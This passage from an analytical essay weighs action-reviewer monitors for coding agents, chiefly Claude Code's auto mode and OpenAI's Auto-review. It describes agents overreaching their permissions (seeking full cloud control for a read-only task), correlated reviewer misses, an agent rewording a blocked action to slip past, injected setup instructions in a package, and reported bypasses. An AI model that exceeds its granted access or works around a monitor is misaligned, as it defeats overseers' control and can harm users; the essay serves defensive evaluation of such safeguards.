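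Gusto also found that auto mode blocked at least one call in about 10 percent of the company's sessions. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. It may be, but false blocks alone would produce the same figure if each session had about 26 reviewed calls and auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of them. Gusto would have to examine the blocked calls to find out how many were dangerous.

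The evidence that people tolerate auto mode is stronger. Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, which gives programmers who used to skip the prompts a reason to accept some review. By December 2026, new interactive sessions in current versions of Claude Code started in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Users can switch it off with a keystroke, though its being the default doesn't prove that they like it.

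### Whether the filter has only moved

A reviewer model that reads text and decides whether to block it is a classifier. Critics who distrust filters at an agent's boundary should therefore distrust it too, even though it sits next to the tools. It misses some harmful actions, it can misread a situation, and an attacker can search for wording that gets past it.

The reviewer's position still makes a considerable difference. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent tried to use a role with full control of the company's cloud account. Filters on the request and the final answer would probably have found nothing wrong. The reviewer had both the request and the role the agent was about to use, and it blocked the action because the two didn't match.

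The 52 overreaching actions involved no planted instructions, so an injection detector had nothing to detect, but the reviewer stopped 43 of them. This is probably the best evidence for the first part of claim D, that checking each action catches what filters miss. OpenAI also found that its reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face runs, which is consistent with the claim.

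A miss by an action reviewer can also do less damage than a miss by an input filter. If an input filter lets a planted instruction through, the agent may follow it for the rest of the session, but an action reviewer has another chance to catch the attack at the next call it reviews. If an attack needed three dangerous calls and the reviewer had an independent 17 percent chance of missing each one, all three would get through about 0.5 percent of the time.

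But the misses are unlikely to be independent. A reviewer that mistakes "clean up the PR" for permission will probably make the same mistake on the next call. Many kinds of harm, such as deleting a database, need only one call anyway. And an agent that kept rewording a forbidden action would have three attempts before auto mode stopped it. The formula for repeated attempts gives about a 43 percent chance that at least one would succeed, again assuming independence. Auto mode's instruction not to work around a block helps only if the agent follows it.

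The reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the agent, since Anthropic's reviewer ran on a Claude model and OpenAI's on a GPT model. Hiding the agent's prose from the reviewer keeps the agent from persuading it, but doesn't help when both models independently reach the same wrong conclusion.

Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that their own testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and don't expect such a system ever to give firm guarantees. In August 2026 the security researcher Rehberger reported getting past auto mode, according to Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that monitors that see only an agent's actions were missing more than before.

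The obvious remedy is to give the reviewer more information that neither an attacker nor the agent can write. Anthropic's later improvements mostly added facts that software can look up, such as whether a repository is public or whether a command would discard unsaved work. These facts help the reviewer judge a call without exposing it to persuasion.

Some dangerous calls would still look ordinary. Willison imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a malicious setup tool before testing. Programmers routinely run setup tools, and neither the user's request nor the command would reveal the problem. He would rather not give the agent access to data and tools that could cause harm.

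Fixed rules can block some of these actions. In Claude Code, a user's rule against a tool or command applies in every mode, even when the prompts are off. Engineers at Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, use such rules to forbid commands that delete whole folders. Anthropic has also given auto mode a category of actions it should never approve, including sending secrets outside, but the reviewer still has to recognise that an action belongs in that category. Anthropic recommends that people keep reviewing an agent's important changes to live systems themselves. An engineer who reads five such commands a day is much more likely to notice a bad one than a tester on the fiftieth prompt of a session.
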